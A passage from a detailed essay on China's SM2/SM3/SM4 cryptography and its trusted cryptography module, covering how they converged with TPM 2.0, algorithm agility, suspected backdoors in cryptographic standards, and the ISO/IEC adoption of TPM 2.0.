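`s + (r + s)d = k (mod n)`

Since t = r + s, this is s + td = k. The public key Q is dG, so the verifier's point is:

`sG + tQ = sG + tdG = (s + td)G = kG`

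That is kG, the point the signer started with, and the verifier has reconstructed it without learning k or d. The point's first coordinate is x1, and adding e to x1 gives r again.

To check this with small numbers, let n = 23, d = 7, k = 10, e = 9 and x1 = 5. Then r = 14. The inverse of 1 + d = 8 modulo 23 is 3, because 3 × 8 = 24, which leaves a remainder of 1. So s = 3 × (10 − 98) mod 23 = 12. The verifier computes t = 26 mod 23 = 3, then s + td = 12 + 21 = 33, which leaves a remainder of 10, the value of k.

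The value k must stay secret because anyone who learns it for a single signature can use the same equation to calculate the private key as d = (k − s) / t, modulo n. Using the same k for two messages also reveals d, because an attacker can combine the two equations to eliminate k. A chip with a poor random number generator, or one that a manufacturer has deliberately weakened, could therefore leak its private key through signatures that look normal. ECDSA, the elliptic-curve signature used in most American products, has the same weakness. In 2019 researchers recovered ECDSA keys from an Intel firmware TPM and an STMicroelectronics TPM by measuring how long each signature took, which revealed partial information about k.

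### The identity value Z

ECDSA hashes only the message. SM2 first hashes a description of the signer:

`Z = H(ENTL || ID || a || b || xG || yG || xQ || yQ)`

ID is a string that names the signer, and ENTL is its length in bits. The numbers a and b define the curve, and the remaining four are the coordinates of G and Q.

Including the public key protects against key substitution. In some signature schemes, an attacker who sees a valid signature can construct a different public key that also verifies it, then claim to have signed the message. With SM2, a different public key changes Z, which changes e, so the original signature almost certainly fails to verify.

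To compute Z, the verifier needs exactly the same ID that the signer used. Two correct implementations will reject each other's signatures if one uses an email address as the ID and the other uses a device number. China's rules for using SM2 avoid this by specifying a default ID, 1234567812345678. The default ID doesn't identify anyone, but Z still includes the public key, which provides most of the protection.

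### Cryptanalysis and international adoption

Public attacks on the three algorithms have worked only against weakened versions or flawed implementations. *Finding Collisions for Round-Reduced SM3* (Mendel, Nad and Schläffer, 2013) presents collisions for a version of SM3 with 20 of its 64 steps. *New Linear Cryptanalysis of Chinese Commercial Block Cipher Standard SM4* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2017) describes an attack on 24 of SM4's 32 rounds, but it requires close to as much computation as trying every key. These margins are normal for algorithms of this kind.

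*Security of the SM2 Signature Scheme Against Generalized Key Substitution Attacks* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2015) proves that an attacker cannot forge SM2 signatures in an idealised model where the attacker can use the curve only through its addition rule. It also proves that Z prevents key substitution if the hash function is treated as ideal. Neither proof rules out a weakness specific to the curve China chose.

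ISO and IEC have since adopted all three. The SM2 signature is in ISO/IEC 14888-3:2018, SM3 is in ISO/IEC 10118-3:2018, and a 2021 amendment added SM4 to ISO/IEC 18033-3. The 2015 edition of the TPM standard therefore supported Chinese algorithms before ISO and IEC had standardised them separately.

Adoption by ISO and IEC means that foreign experts had a chance to object and that the algorithms have stable public descriptions in English. It is weaker evidence that the algorithms have no hidden flaws, because ISO and IEC also adopted Dual_EC_DRBG, the best-known case of a suspected backdoor in a cryptographic standard.

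### Why states distrust each other's constants

Most cryptographic algorithms contain fixed numbers. A designer might choose them so that the algorithm looks sound to everyone else but the designer can break it using secret knowledge. The designer might then be able to forge attestation reports, so a state that accepts signatures made with a rival's algorithm has to consider whether the rival can produce them without the signing key.

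Dual_EC_DRBG was a random number generator that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) standardised in 2006. It used two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. At each step the generator used its secret state s to compute an output from the point sQ and a new state from the point sP.

Suppose that whoever chose the points knew a number e such that P = eQ. An outsider who sees an output can't calculate s. But the designer can recover the point sQ by trying about 65,000 possibilities for the 16 bits that the generator discards, and multiply it by e:

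`e(sQ) = s(eQ) = sP`

This gives the generator's next state and therefore all of its later output. Microsoft cryptographers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson pointed this out in 2007. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 strengthened suspicions that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had planted the weakness, and NIST withdrew the generator in 2014. Nobody has publicly shown that the NSA knew e, but users could not rule it out, which was enough to discredit the generator.

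Juniper Networks used Dual_EC_DRBG in its firewalls with its own choice of Q, and in 2015 the company disclosed that someone had inserted unauthorised code. Researchers found that the intruder had replaced Juniper's Q with another. This was a further setback for the United States, because it showed that a backdoor one state can use may also be exploited by its rivals.

NIST's elliptic curves raised a related worry. A curve such as P-256 depends on a coefficient that comes from hashing a "seed" number with SHA-1. The NSA supplied the seeds and never explained where they came from. The hash stopped the agency from choosing the coefficient directly, but if it had known of a rare kind of weak curve, it could have tried seeds until one produced such a curve.

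Anthropic (October 2026), in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins*, announced that an internal Claude model had found the origin of the NIST elliptic curve seeds in under half an hour. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator that started from the computer's clock, not from the joke phrase that an NSA employee remembered and that people had been searching for. Filippo Valsorda (October 2026), a cryptographer who had offered a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reported in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* that he had reproduced the result.

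This makes a backdoor in the NIST curves much less plausible, because finding a rare weak curve would have required an enormous number of attempts and a clock provides relatively few starting points. But the explanation came 26 years after NIST adopted the curves, and states that had already built their own alternatives are unlikely to abandon them now.

China has published less about its own curve. The SM2 standard gives the prime number, the coefficients and the starting point, but no seed for the recommended curve and no account of how its designers chose the coefficient b. Some of the other numbers have obvious engineering reasons, since the prime has a form that makes arithmetic fast and the coefficient a has the same convenient value, p − 3, as in the NIST curves. Anyone can also check that the curve avoids the known classes of weakness.

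There is no public evidence of a backdoor in SM2, and China has a strong reason not to have planted one, since its own government and infrastructure depend on the algorithm. American agencies relied on the NIST curves too, but today outsiders can account for the seeds used to generate those curves and cannot account for the coefficient in SM2.

Outsiders can sometimes reconstruct a designer's choices. China first published SM4's S-box only as a table, but cryptographers soon worked out that it follows an algebraic rule similar to the one in AES. Russian designers had presented the S-box in two of their algorithms as random, but Léo Perrin (2019), in *Partitions in the S-Box of Streebog and Kuznyechik*, found a very strong structure in it. Nobody has used this structure in an attack, but it made the designers' account hard to believe.

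Even a published derivation may not be enough to show that a curve is safe. In *How to Manipulate Curve Standards*, Bernstein, Chou and colleagues (2015) searched through many natural-looking procedures for generating a curve from a familiar mathematical constant until they found one that put the digits BADA55 in one of the coefficients. Someone could search for a secretly weak curve in the same way. It is therefore reasonable for a state to insist on its own algorithms even if it can't point to a flaw in anyone else's.

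### Convergence on TPM 2.0

China kept its algorithms but later replaced most of the first TCM's interface. OSCCA's *GM/T 0012-2020* (2020), which took effect in July 2021, superseded the 2012 interface standard. According to its foreword, the drafters deleted the content of five old chapters and wrote a new chapter on commands with reference to ISO/IEC 11889-3:2015, the command volume of TPM 2.0. They also drew on ISO/IEC 11889-2:2015 for the appendix on data structures.

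The revised national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *GB/T 29829-2022* (2022), also replaced the old service interface with new TCM commands. OSCCA then updated its own platform standard to match, as *GM/T 0011-2023* (2023), which has been in force since June 2024. All three documents arrange the commands in the same 20 groups.

These groups appear in the same order in the Trusted Computing Group's command volume for TPM 2.0, from startup and self-tests through sessions, objects and signatures to non-volatile storage. Two committees working independently are very unlikely to have chosen the same order. The TCM lacks separate groups for auditing commands, upgrading firmware in the field, and clocks and timers.

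The best evidence of a shared design is enhanced authorization, which *Formal Analysis of Enhanced Authorization in the TPM 2.0* (Shao, Qin and colleagues, 2015) identifies as an innovation of TPM 2.0. It lets a key's owner require more than a password, for instance that the computer has loaded approved software. The chip starts with an empty policy digest and extends it each time the caller satisfies a condition, much as it extends a PCR with a measurement. It allows the key to be used only if the final digest matches the one stored with the key. The first TCM's AP protocol had none of these features.

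Key hierarchies are also new to the TCM. TPM 1.2 had only one, for storage. TPM 2.0 has separate hierarchies for the computer's firmware, its owner and the endorsement keys, each derived from its own secret seed. GM/T 0011-2023 adopts these primary seeds, which never leave the chip. Changing a seed makes every key derived from it useless.

Dictionary-attack commands, which manage the lockout after repeated wrong passwords, are weaker evidence because TPM 1.2 and the first TCM already had one, called `ResetLockValue`. But TPM 2.0 expanded the feature and gave it its own command group, and the TCM copied that arrangement.

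GM/T 0012-2020 also matches TPM 2.0 in its details. It gives the new commands the prefix `TCM2_`, where TPM 2.0 has `TPM2_`, and describes the same three ways of restarting the chip. When the computer wakes from sleep, the TCM restores all of its platform controls except `phEnable` and `phEnableNV`. TPM 2.0 makes the same exceptions and uses the same names.

GM/T 0011-2023 lists six kinds of attestation, which match one for one those in the Trusted Computing Group's explanation of TPM 2.0. It also adopts TPM 2.0's defence against forged quotes, which is to start every genuine quote with a special value. GB/T 29829-2022 has a 27-part appendix on how the TCM works, which follows the chapters of TPM 2.0's architecture volume with only a few gaps.

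Some differences remain:

- The Chinese standards cite SM2, SM3 and SM4 as their algorithms, with no reference to RSA, AES or SHA-256.
- Certificates follow a Chinese national format, and the 2023 standard still has rules for loading and destroying a platform encryption key.
- A TCM has to implement every command in GM/T 0012-2020, whereas TPM 2.0 leaves separate profiles to decide which commands each class of product needs.

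Matching names also don't guarantee that a TPM 2.0 driver will work with a TCM. The driver and chip exchange numeric codes, and the driver will fail if the codes or the data layout differ. The two designs have clearly converged on concepts and command structure, but driver compatibility has to be tested on actual chips.

The people who wrote the Chinese standards knew TPM 2.0 well. Qin Yu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences helped draft the 2012 compliance tests, co-wrote the 2015 analysis of enhanced authorization, and helped draft the 2020 and 2022 standards. The organisations behind GM/T 0012-2020 included a People's Liberation Army university, so at least one military institution helped adapt a design from an American-led consortium.

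Chinese experts also changed how they described the project. In 2011 Feng and colleagues presented the TCM as an independent system that had broken international technology companies' monopoly. The introduction to GB/T 29829-2022 instead describes the interface as based on Chinese algorithms and trusted computing technology that ISO standards had adopted. Chinese drafters could now borrow from TPM 2.0 and still present the result as partly their own, because the international standard already allowed their algorithms.

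## How TPM 2.0 lets each country choose its algorithms

TPM 2.0 assigns a number to each cryptographic algorithm, and its commands and data structures have fields for those numbers. A caller can get an SM2 key instead of an American elliptic-curve key by sending the same command with a few different bytes. TPM 1.2 offered no such choice, and the TCG could not add one without redesigning most of the chip's data structures.

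### How SHA-1 and RSA constrained TPM 1.2

A SHA-1 digest is 20 bytes long, and TPM 1.2 used that length throughout. Its PCRs were 20 bytes, according to Osborn and Challener, and so were its passwords and nonces. A TPM 1.2 quote was a signature over a 48-byte record: a 4-byte version number, the letters QUOT, a 20-byte digest of the PCRs and a 20-byte nonce. The record had no field for the hash function because TPM 1.2 used only one.

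RSA was just as hard to replace, because TPM 1.2 relied on it to protect stored keys. The chip encrypted each stored key in a single operation with a 2,048-bit RSA key, which produces 256 bytes. Padding took up two digest lengths plus two bytes, which left this much room:

`256 - (2 × 20) - 2 = 214 bytes`

The record for a stored RSA key consisted of a type byte, two passwords, a digest of the key's public data, a length field and one of the key's two prime factors:

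`1 + 20 + 20 + 20 + 4 + 128 = 193 bytes`

The record fitted with 21 bytes to spare. With a 32-byte hash such as SHA-256, the padding would have left only 190 bytes for the record, which would have grown to 229. Switching to such a hash would therefore have broken key storage.

Splitting the record between two RSA operations would have been slow, and larger RSA keys would have made the chip slower and more expensive. TPM 2.0 instead encrypts stored keys with a block cipher, which can handle a record of any length. Elliptic curves can't encrypt a record directly as RSA can, so this change also made them practical. A 256-bit elliptic-curve key is about as strong as a 3,072-bit RSA key, so curves save space on a small chip.

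### Why the TCG wanted replaceable algorithms

The 2005 attack on SHA-1 was one reason for the redesign, although the Trusted Computing Group (TCG) did not think the attack had broken TPM 1.2. The TCG's *SHA-1 Uses in TPM v1.2* reviewed the chip's uses of the hash function and found one weakness. The chip generally added fresh random values before hashing, so an attacker could not prepare a collision in advance, but in the RSA signature command the added value came from outside the TPM.

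Those precautions protect data that the chip hashes itself. They don't help when firmware hashes a bootloader and sends the chip the digest, because an attacker who wrote the bootloader controls all the input. Attacks also tend to improve, so it made sense to plan for replacing SHA-1's successor as well. The TCG therefore adopted algorithm agility, a design that lets it add or replace algorithms without changing the commands that use them.

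Supporting national algorithms appears to have been a secondary motive for the design of TPM 2.0. Osborn and Challener present Chinese algorithms as something the new design could accommodate once China had published them. The introduction to the Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Algorithm Registry* (2023) gives commercial and technical reasons for supporting several algorithms. TCG members sell in markets with different regulatory requirements, and a product that supports several algorithms remains useful when one of them weakens. The introduction doesn't mention China, but the TPM 2.0 architecture volume has an annex on implementing SM2, SM3 and SM4.

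Problems with SHA-1 most likely forced the redesign, and China benefited from it. Since the TCG had to add an algorithm field to every structure anyway, supporting Chinese algorithms took little extra work. Manufacturers that had lost sales in China after 2006 had an obvious interest in adding that support.

### The algorithm registry

The registry is a list of 16-bit numbers, written below in hexadecimal. Elliptic curves have a separate list because a signature method and the curve it uses are chosen independently.

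| Purpose | Common in American products | Number | Chinese counterpart | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | SHA-256 | 0x000B | SM3 | 0x0012 |
| Block cipher | AES | 0x0006 | SM4 | 0x0013 |
| Elliptic-curve signature | ECDSA | 0x0018 | SM2 | 0x001B |
| Curve | NIST P-256 | 0x0003 | SM2 P-256 | 0x0020 |

Early drafts of TPM 2.0 listed the algorithms in the volume on data structures. The Trusted Computing Group then moved them to the registry so that it could add an algorithm without reissuing the main specification. It published the current version of the registry in July 2025.

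Other standards can use the registry's identifiers. One data model for managing network equipment does so, and marks whether each identifier applies to TPM 1.2, TPM 2.0 or both (Netconf Central, 2024).

The Trusted Computing Group (TCG) adds algorithms to its registry according to its members' needs and does no cryptanalysis of its own, so a listing is not an endorsement. This made it easier to admit China's SM2, SM3 and SM4, since American companies did not have to vouch for them. The registry also includes Camellia, a Japanese block cipher, and the German Brainpool curves, which the TCG added in 2020.

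American practice treats signatures and key exchange as separate algorithms, and the registry gives each its own number. China's SM2 standard instead combines signatures, encryption and key exchange under one name, so its number, 0x001B, can mean any of the three, depending on where it appears. A program that finds SM2 on a chip's list of algorithms has to check further to learn which of these functions the chip offers.

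### How the chip uses the numbers

TPM 2.0 normally stores or sends a digest with a number identifying the hash function that produced it. SHA-256 and SM3 digests are both 32 bytes long, so software needs the number to tell them apart, whereas it could tell SHA-1 from SHA-256 by length alone.

The same rule applies to keys. Each key has a public area, a record that lists its type, permissions, algorithms and public key. The TPM hashes this record to produce the key's Name:

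`Name = nameAlg || H(public area)`

Here nameAlg is the number that identifies the hash function H. When a caller authorizes a command with a keyed hash, the calculation includes the Name of each key involved, so malicious software between the caller and the chip cannot substitute another key. Each Name begins with the hash function's number, so an attacker who had broken SHA-1 could not present a SHA-1 Name as a SHA-256 Name.

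A key's Name depends on every byte of its public area, so implementations have to encode keys identically. The Trusted Computing Group therefore requires implementations to pad short elliptic-curve coordinates with leading zeros. If one program dropped a zero and another kept it, they would calculate different Names for the same key.

PCRs come in banks, each with its own hash function. A TPM with two banks has two copies of a register. When the computer loads a kernel K, the firmware or bootloader extends both:

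`PCR_sha256 = SHA256(PCR_sha256 || SHA256(K))`

`PCR_sm3 = SM3(PCR_sm3 || SM3(K))`

One extend command can carry both digests, each with its algorithm's number. With a 32-byte hash, a PC's 24 registers take up 768 bytes per bank, so manufacturers have a reason to limit the number of active banks. Authorized software can choose which banks are active, and the change takes effect when the chip next restarts. The firmware then has to extend every active bank, because later software could put false measurements in any bank the firmware skipped.

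Software can query the TPM for the algorithms, curves, commands and banks it supports, but it must also be able to handle the result. In the open-source bootloader U-Boot, *tpm v2* stopped with an error about too many PCRs on chips that reported five banks, one of them for SM3. The chips were following the specification, but the programmers had not allowed for that many banks. A change to *tpm v2* added SM3 because of this failure.

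TPM 2.0 also allows several root keys in each hierarchy, whereas TPM 1.2 had one storage root key and one endorsement key, both RSA. TPM 2.0 derives each root key from its hierarchy's seed and a template that specifies the algorithm. The same seed and template always give the same key, so the chip can recreate its root keys when needed instead of storing them all.

In December 2018, the Trusted Computing Group added endorsement key templates for RSA, three NIST curves and SM2. One chip can therefore have both an American-style and a Chinese-style identity. The manufacturer still has to arrange a certificate for each key it wants verifiers to accept.

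### What the library leaves to profiles

The TPM 2.0 specification is a library that defines how each feature works but leaves many features optional. A second document, the profile, sets the requirements for a class of products, such as PCs or cars. According to the Trusted Computing Group, the library alone is not enough to build a TPM. For example, it doesn't fix the number of platform configuration registers (PCRs).

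The library's guide for profile writers lists what they have to decide, including the hash functions, ciphers, curves and key sizes, the number of PCR banks, and which commands are mandatory, optional or forbidden. The profile also covers the endorsement certificates that a manufacturer must install. When the Trusted Computing Group (TCG) added post-quantum algorithms, for example, version 1.07 of the PC profile set the minimum. The TCG's *Is your TPM truly PQC ready?* explains that the profile separates mandatory commands and parameter sets from optional ones.

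This arrangement let China and the United States support one specification without agreeing on a single algorithm. The Trusted Computing Group makes only two entries in the registry mandatory for every TPM. One is a general object type for secret keys and sealed data, and the other means "no algorithm". Two chips could therefore conform to the library but share no hash function, signature method or cipher. Germany objected to the optional features when the specification went to ISO/IEC.

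The profiles are less neutral than the library. The registry labels an algorithm "TCG Standard" if at least one TCG specification requires it. In 2023, RSA, AES, SHA-256, ECDSA and the P-256 curve all had that label. SM2, SM3, SM4 and the SM2 curve were only "Assigned", meaning they had numbers but no TCG specification required them. The PC profile requires RSA, SHA-256 and AES, so a chip with only Chinese algorithms can conform to the library but not to that profile. A manufacturer that wants one chip for both markets must include both suites.

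### Creating a key in each suite

Suppose that a caller wants a key for signing quotes, first with P-256 and SHA-256 and then with SM2 and SM3. It sends `TPM2_CreatePrimary`, the command for creating a root key, with a template. The two templates look like this:

| Field | P-256 and SHA-256 | SM2 and SM3 |
|---|---|---|
| Key type (elliptic curve) | 00 23 | 00 23 |
| **Hash for the key's Name** | 00 0B | 00 12 |
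| Permissions | 00 05 00 72 | 00 05 00 72 |
| Access policy (none) | 00 00 | 00 00 |
| Cipher for protecting other keys (none) | 00 10 | 00 10 |
| **Signature method** | 00 18 | 00 1B |
| **Hash for signing** | 00 0B | 00 12 |
| **Curve** | 00 03 | 00 20 |
| Key derivation method (none) | 00 10 | 00 10 |
| Public key (empty until the TPM creates it) | 00 00 00 00 | 00 00 00 00 |

The permissions are a set of yes-or-no flags. Here they specify a key that the TPM generates itself, that can never leave the chip, and that cannot be used to sign outside data disguised as a quote.

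Each template is 24 bytes long. With an empty password and no optional data, the whole command is 65 bytes long, and the two versions differ only in four bytes of the template. The TPM returns the same public area with the two 32-byte coordinates of the new public key added.

### Quoting a register in each suite

The caller then sends `TPM2_Quote` with the verifier's nonce and a list of registers. Suppose the caller asks for PCR 4, where a PC's firmware records the bootloader. The caller doesn't need to specify a signature method, because the key already has one. If the nonce, password and temporary key number are the same in both cases, the two commands differ in a single byte, because the number for the PCR bank is 00 0B in one and 00 12 in the other.

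More of the reply changes. Broken by Design's *TPM2 Quote*, a short technical reference, lists the fields in the record that the TPM signs. The lengths below include the small fields that give the size of each value:

| Field | Bytes | Effect of switching to SM2 and SM3 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 4 | None |
| Record type (quote) | 2 | None |
| Signing key's Name, combined with its parent's | 36 | New hash number and digest |
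| Nonce | 34 | None |
| Clock and restart counters | 17 | None |
| Firmware version | 8 | None |
| PCR selection | 10 | New hash number |
| Digest of the selected PCRs | 34 | New digest |

The record is 145 bytes long in both suites. It is followed by a 72-byte signature, which contains a number for the signature method, a number for the hash and two 32-byte values, r and s. The SM2 version has different numbers and values but the same layout. A program that only stores or forwards quotes can handle either version.

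This works because ECDSA and SM2 take the same inputs, a digest and a private key, and produce the same kind of output. Post-quantum signatures fit this pattern less well, so the Trusted Computing Group had to add new commands for them.

### Why one suite is not enough for a verifier

A verifier that supports only P-256 and SHA-256 can read every field of the Chinese quote, including the nonce, the firmware version and the PCR digest. It can also identify the signature as SM2 from the number 0x001B, but it can't establish that a TPM produced the record because it can't check that signature.

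To check the signature, the verifier would have to hash the 145 bytes with SM3 and then apply the SM2 equation on the SM2 curve. An ECDSA check would fail because it would start from the wrong digest, use the wrong equation, and work on a curve, P-256, that almost certainly does not contain the public key. Likewise, a verifier with only the Chinese suite could not check an ECDSA signature made on P-256.

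The verifier also needs SM3 to judge the contents. Its list of approved software may contain SHA-256 digests, and no one can convert a SHA-256 digest of a bootloader into an SM3 digest. So the verifier needs either a copy of the bootloader or a list of SM3 digests from someone it trusts. The certificate for the endorsement key may also carry an SM2 signature.

The signing key and the PCR bank are separate choices, so a TPM that supports both suites can use a P-256 key to quote an SM3 bank. The TPM hashes the selected registers with the signing key's hash function, in this case SHA-256. An American verifier could then check the signature with its usual software, but it would still need SM3 to replay the boot log.

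A chip with both suites could instead maintain both banks and answer each verifier using that verifier's algorithms. Neither side would have to rely on the other's cryptography, but both would still rely on the same chip and on the firmware to send matching measurements to the two banks.

Adding the missing suite to a verifier requires only software, since both countries have published their algorithms. It is less certain that a government will accept evidence that depends on an algorithm it did not choose.

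### Who calculates SM2's identity value

SM2 fits the shared commands partly because the TPM implements only some of it. The Trusted Computing Group leaves the caller to hash the identity value Z with the message. To sign an ordinary document, an application calculates Z, hashes it with the document, and passes the digest to the TPM. Z is constant for a given key and identity, so the application can store it.

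Quotes are different because the TPM itself generates the record, and the TCG decided to leave Z out of them. No system existed for distributing the identity strings that go into Z, and a fixed string could also let outsiders link a user's quotes.

The most serious problem was that Z would defeat the TPM's defence against forged quotes, which depends on the four-byte marker at the start of every genuine one. Suppose that quotes did include Z:

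1. The TPM would sign a digest of Z, then the four-byte marker, then the rest of the quote.
2. An attacker could write a false quote, put Z in front of it and ask the TPM to hash the result as an ordinary message.
3. The TPM would check the first four bytes, find the start of Z and allow the signature.
4. The signature would be indistinguishable from one on a genuine quote.

Because Z differs from key to key, the TPM would need much more complicated checks to find a marker that came after it. Omitting Z keeps the marker at the front.

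Zhang, Yang and colleagues proved in 2015 that Z prevents key substitution, so the TCG overstates its case when it also argues that Z does not improve the security of SM2 signatures. But a quote contains the signing key's Name, which depends on the public key. A verifier that checks this field should get much the same protection, so omitting Z probably weakens security only slightly.

Omitting Z does reduce compatibility somewhat. A standard SM2 library that always adds Z will reject genuine TPM quotes, so a verifier needs special code that hashes the record without it. The TCG acknowledges that these signatures do not fully comply with the Chinese standard, but considers this harmless because a quote only has meaning in the context of a TPM. A strict Chinese compliance assessor might disagree.

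### Methods that callers cannot choose

Choosing the Chinese suite changes the algorithms but not all of the methods that combine them. TPM 2.0 uses a NIST procedure to derive keys from its seeds. When it transfers a key to another TPM protected by an elliptic-curve key, it creates the shared secret with a NIST method, even if the curve is SM2. China has its own SM2 method for public-key encryption, but the 2019 edition of the library does not use it.

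A Chinese TPM 2.0 chip therefore still follows American publications for some of its internal work. This is less worrying than using an American curve, because these procedures don't depend on unexplained constants. But it means algorithm agility doesn't let each country replace all of the cryptography.

### One command for three key exchanges

Key exchange lets two devices agree on a secret over a public network, usually so that they can encrypt later messages. TPM 2.0 uses the same two commands for three protocols: the Full Unified Model and MQV, which NIST has standardised, and China's SM2 key exchange. `TPM2_EC_Ephemeral` creates a temporary key for one session. `TPM2_ZGen_2Phase` then combines the device's keys with the other device's public keys, and a number passed to this command selects the protocol.

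Suppose that one device has a long-term private key a and a temporary private key x, with public keys A = aG and X = xG. The other has b and y, with public keys B = bG and Y = yG. The first device's TPM calculates:

- **Full Unified Model:** `Z1 = aB` and `Z2 = xY`
- **MQV:** `Z = (x + da)(Y + eB)`
- **SM2:** `Z = (a + dx)(B + eY)`

This Z is a shared secret and has nothing to do with the identity value in SM2 signatures. The numbers d and e come from roughly the lower half of the first coordinates of X and Y. The formulas omit a factor that equals 1 on both P-256 and the SM2 curve. With SM2, both devices arrive at the same point:

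`(a + dx)(B + eY) = (a + dx)(b + ey)G = (b + ey)(A + dX)`

SM2 is essentially MQV with the long-term and temporary keys swapped, apart from a one-bit difference in the length of d and e, so it was natural for the two to share a command. Manufacturers can also easily leave the command out, because the compiler skips the whole file of sample code for it, the Trusted Computing Group's *ZGen 2Phase* (2014), unless they have enabled it.

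The command has the TPM return the raw shared secret to the host computer, where software hashes it into a session key. This is a weakness because any malware that can read the host's memory can read the secret. The TCG may have chosen this design because the protocols hash different inputs, so leaving that step to software kept the command general.

*A Comprehensive Formal Security Analysis and Revision of the Two-Phase Key Exchange* (Zhang and Zhao, 2020) examines how an attacker could exploit this exchange. The Full Unified Model fares worst because its first value, Z1, depends only on the two long-term keys and is therefore the same in every session between the same devices. An attacker who learns Z1 once can impersonate one device to the other indefinitely.

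MQV and SM2 are vulnerable to unknown key-share attacks, in which a device shares a key with a party other than the intended one. In one attack on SM2, the attacker registers a public key calculated from the victim's key and obtains the raw secret from another device. The TCG warns in its specification that both protocols may be vulnerable to such attacks.

TPM hardware blocks the known attacks on MQV and SM2 if everyone uses it. A TPM generates its long-term keys randomly, so an attacker can't make it produce a specially calculated key. It also performs only its defined commands, so an attacker who controls the host can't use a private key in arbitrary calculations.

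Zhang and Zhao also tested whether d and e are unpredictable enough, since MQV and SM2 produce them by truncating a coordinate instead of hashing it. They generated 16,384 points on each of 17 curves and estimated the min-entropy, a measure of randomness based on the most likely outcome. The estimate was 125.8 bits for the SM2 curve and 126.9 bits for a SHA-2 hash, a difference too small to help an attacker. Results for the other curves were similar.

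Sharing a command between protocols could create another risk. The TPM doesn't check whether the other device's key belongs to the same protocol, so an attacker might answer an MQV session with an SM2 key. Zhang and Zhao built a security model that covers all three protocols at once and proved that such a mismatch does not compromise the honest device's session.

Their proof has demanding conditions:

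- Every device on the network must use a TPM-generated long-term key.
- No attacker can extract a private key from any TPM.
- The host must keep the raw values of the Full Unified Model secret.

One device that runs the protocol in ordinary software, or one chip that an attacker has physically broken into, could endanger sessions between other devices. Zhang and Zhao consider it impractical to require an intact TPM in every device, because real networks usually include some devices without TPMs.

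They propose that the TPM calculate the session key itself. The caller would supply the identities of both devices, and the chip would hash them with the shared secret and return only the result. They proved that this version is secure even if some devices have no TPM and attackers can extract keys from others. The change would add one hash to the chip's work, which takes far less time than the curve calculations, but it would alter the command's inputs and outputs for all three protocols.

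## How TPM 2.0 became an ISO/IEC standard

The Trusted Computing Group (TCG) wrote TPM 2.0 and submitted the finished text to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). National standards bodies approved it in 2015, with China, Russia and the United States voting in favour. Germany had asked the TCG to withdraw it, partly because the text was so flexible that it guaranteed little. China does not appear to have published its reasons for voting yes, but the text and the history of two other Chinese proposals give some idea of what made agreement possible.

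### The PAS route

ISO and IEC handle information technology through a shared committee, JTC 1. Its experts usually draft standards themselves, which can take years. The Publicly Available Specification (PAS) route skips the drafting and puts an outside organisation's existing text straight to a vote.

Under ISO/IEC's *Consolidated JTC 1 Supplement 2024* (2024), any organisation that owned such a text could apply to become a recognised submitter. It had to describe how open it was, how it would cooperate with JTC 1 and how it handled intellectual property. The countries that participate in JTC 1 then had 12 weeks to vote on the application. Recognition lasted two years, and the countries could renew it for five years at a time. Newberry (2023), in *Preparing a Specification for PAS Submission*, counted only 15 recognised submitters. With each specification, the submitter had to send a report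 on how well the text met JTC 1's criteria for quality, consensus, consistency with other standards, and maintenance.

Each country has one vote on the specification, cast by its national standards body. Companies and consortia cannot vote. According to Quality Digest's coverage of a 2008 decision on Microsoft's Office document format, approval required at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members to be positive and no more than a quarter of all votes to be negative.

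The Office case also shows that comments could change the result. The format failed its first ballot in September 2007. Countries then discussed the comments at a meeting and had 30 days to change their votes. The format passed, with 75 percent of participating members in favour.

JTC 1 did not hold such a meeting automatically. In October 2014, the month of Germany's comments on TPM 2.0, the consortium OASIS received the ballot report on its own PAS submission, a format for business documents. According to OASIS's *UBL next steps at JTC 1*, JTC 1 wanted an official response from OASIS to each comment before deciding whether to hold a meeting.

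A PAS submitter can also keep control of the text after publication, as the Trusted Computing Group (TCG) has done with ISO/IEC 11889. Countries can report problems, but the TCG decides under its own procedures whether to change anything and when to submit a new edition. A government outside the TCG can vote for or against each edition but therefore has much less influence over its content.

### The 2009 adoption of TPM 1.2

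The TCG set up a liaison with JTC 1's security subcommittee, SC 27, in 2007 and became a PAS submitter in 2008. JTC 1 published TPM 1.2 in four parts in May 2009 as ISO/IEC 11889:2009.

The announcement by the Trusted Computing Group (2009) did not break down the vote by country, and no public record appears to show how China voted. China had reason to vote no, because it had banned the use of foreign TPMs two years earlier and was promoting the TCM. But its regulator had also used TPM 1.2 to test Chinese-made chips, and Lenovo had a seat on the TCG's board, so a yes vote is also plausible. A Chinese no vote alone could not have blocked the standard.

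China's domestic policy restricted foreign TPMs, but the public evidence does not show that China opposed the 2009 standard, so its position in 2015 may not have been a change.

### The TPM 2.0 ballot

The TCG submitted TPM 2.0 as a replacement for the 2009 edition. JTC 1 sent the four-part draft to national bodies in 2014, and Germany's comments are dated 8 October. *ISO/IEC FDIS 11889-2* (2015), from Germany's standards body, DIN, lists a final draft of Part 2 from April 2015. Countries can normally only accept or reject a final draft, so any changes in response to the 2014 comments had to be in it already.

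On 29 June 2015 the Trusted Computing Group (2015) announced that the standard had passed, and listed 23 countries that had approved it in the final ballot:

- **Europe:** Belgium, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, France, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Russia and the United Kingdom.
- **Asia and the Pacific:** Australia, China, Japan, Malaysia and South Korea.
- **North America:** Canada and the United States.
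- **Africa and the Middle East:** Ghana, Lebanon, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates.

The TCG did not list votes against or abstentions. If the 2008 thresholds still applied and the list is complete, there were at most seven votes against, because eight out of 31 would be more than a quarter. Germany is not on the list, so it voted no, abstained or did not vote.

JTC 1 published the standard on 15 December 2015. Its second part, on data structures, refers to six documents from China's GM/T series of cryptography standards, according to the catalogue entry for ISO/IEC (2015). One covers SM4, another SM3, and the other four are parts of the SM2 standard. Engineers in any country who want to add these algorithms to a TPM therefore have to work from specifications issued by the regulator that had banned foreign TPMs.

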